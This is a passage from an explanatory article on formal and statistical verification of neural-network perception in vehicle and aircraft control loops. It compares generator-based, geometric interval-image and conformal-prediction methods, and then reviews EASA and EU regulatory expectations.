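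The guarantee depends on assumptions about the image. The method converts the output of an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness, into black-and-white images. The target must be clearly visible. Noise may add up to a set number of stray pixels, but it may not erase pixels along the target's edges. For the real images, the team chose that number by measuring the noise in its recordings, so a noisier camera could invalidate the guarantee.

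### Replacing the camera with a generator

Closed-loop verification follows the full cycle in which the vehicle's position determines the image, the image determines the steering or braking, and the vehicle moves to a new position. Cai, Fan and Bak replace the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the vehicle's state and a few numbers representing variation in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network with few inputs. In their two studies, one controller estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway and the other sets a car's braking force, so neither returns bounding boxes.

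The taxiing aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and its controller acts once per second. Cai and colleagues divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and compute which cells the aircraft can reach from any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line. An earlier method bounded the steering separately from the position, which lost the link between them, and ended with 661 reachable cells. Keeping the link and analysing two control steps together reduced the number to 240. In both cases the set stopped changing, which proves that the simulated aircraft converges to the area around the centre line.

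The braking study divides distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 100 × 100 cells. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even for a car that was almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but that is enough to cross into the next cell. The verifier must then include every position in that cell, up to 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle, so the starting cell cannot be proved safe.

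Joining several steps before rounding up to whole cells reduces this error. The team proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe with two steps and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted five times per second instead of 20, 3.5% of the cells stayed undecided, because the car moves further in each step and the rounding matters less. The slower controller was easier to verify but slightly less safe, with 4.4% more cells that led to a collision in simulation.

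All these proofs depend on the image generator. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. In the braking study, each of the four numbers that vary the surroundings must stay within 0.01 of zero, and no measurement shows which real conditions this range covers.

### Replacing the camera with geometry

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, instead uses a three-dimensional computer model of the surroundings. For a region of possible camera positions, it computes an interval image, which gives the lowest and highest red, green and blue values for every pixel and contains every possible view from that region. A verifier then finds which directions the network could choose, such as left, right or straight ahead, and the vehicle's equations give the next region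 for each.

If a path of regions touches an object, the collision may be real, or it may appear only because the ranges are loose. Habeeb and colleagues trace the collision back to the part of the starting region that leads to it, compute tighter interval images for that part, and divide it where necessary. They report that this works in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. An earlier method, which divided space into regions within which the view is exactly the same, could not handle such scenes.

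The geometry makes the link between position and image explicit, so the user doesn't have to trust a trained generator. But the proof covers only the modelled scene, which has fixed objects and colours, a camera that always points in the same direction, and no rain, glare or moving pedestrians.

### Measuring the perception error instead

A third approach leaves out the images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the perception network's output as the true value plus an error. It estimates a bound on the error from recorded runs, then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the error stays within that bound.

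The bound has to hold throughout a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the engineers want 95% confidence that the bound holds at every step. If they treat each step separately, they need 99.95% confidence per step, for which conformal inference requires at least 1,999 recorded runs. Using a single score for the entire run reduces that minimum to 19, because that score only has to stay below the limit in 95% of runs.

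Geng and colleagues reduce the bounds further by letting them depend on the vehicle's state. A camera image may be blurred at high speed and sharp at low speed, so one bound for all speeds would be too loose for most of the run. They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and on a model racing car with a laser scanner. The reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on time. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones.

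### What regulators ask for

Neither proof nor testing is enough on its own. Habeeb and colleagues cite an estimate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take 30 billion miles of tests. That distance equals a billion hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. By the rule for failure-free tests, 95% confidence would take three times that distance.

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to test the trained model against its requirements and on separate test data. They also have to verify that the model is stable throughout its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones, and to repeat such checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Applicants may use formal methods as one source of this evidence, but EASA does not require a proof for every model.

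EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for this purpose in April 2023. The competition's benchmark on aircraft part wear, which Collins proposed, gives examples of such properties. Its networks estimate a part's remaining life from sensor readings. One property limits how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the expected direction as a part's condition changes. Engineers can write precise rules like these because each input is a physical measurement, unlike a pixel in a runway photograph.

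European rules for cars rely more on testing. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis with simulations, track tests and road tests. It also requires manufacturers to report safety problems once the vehicles are in use. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulator is credible. The regulation does not require formal proofs about neural networks, so a detector certificate could serve only as supporting evidence in the audit.
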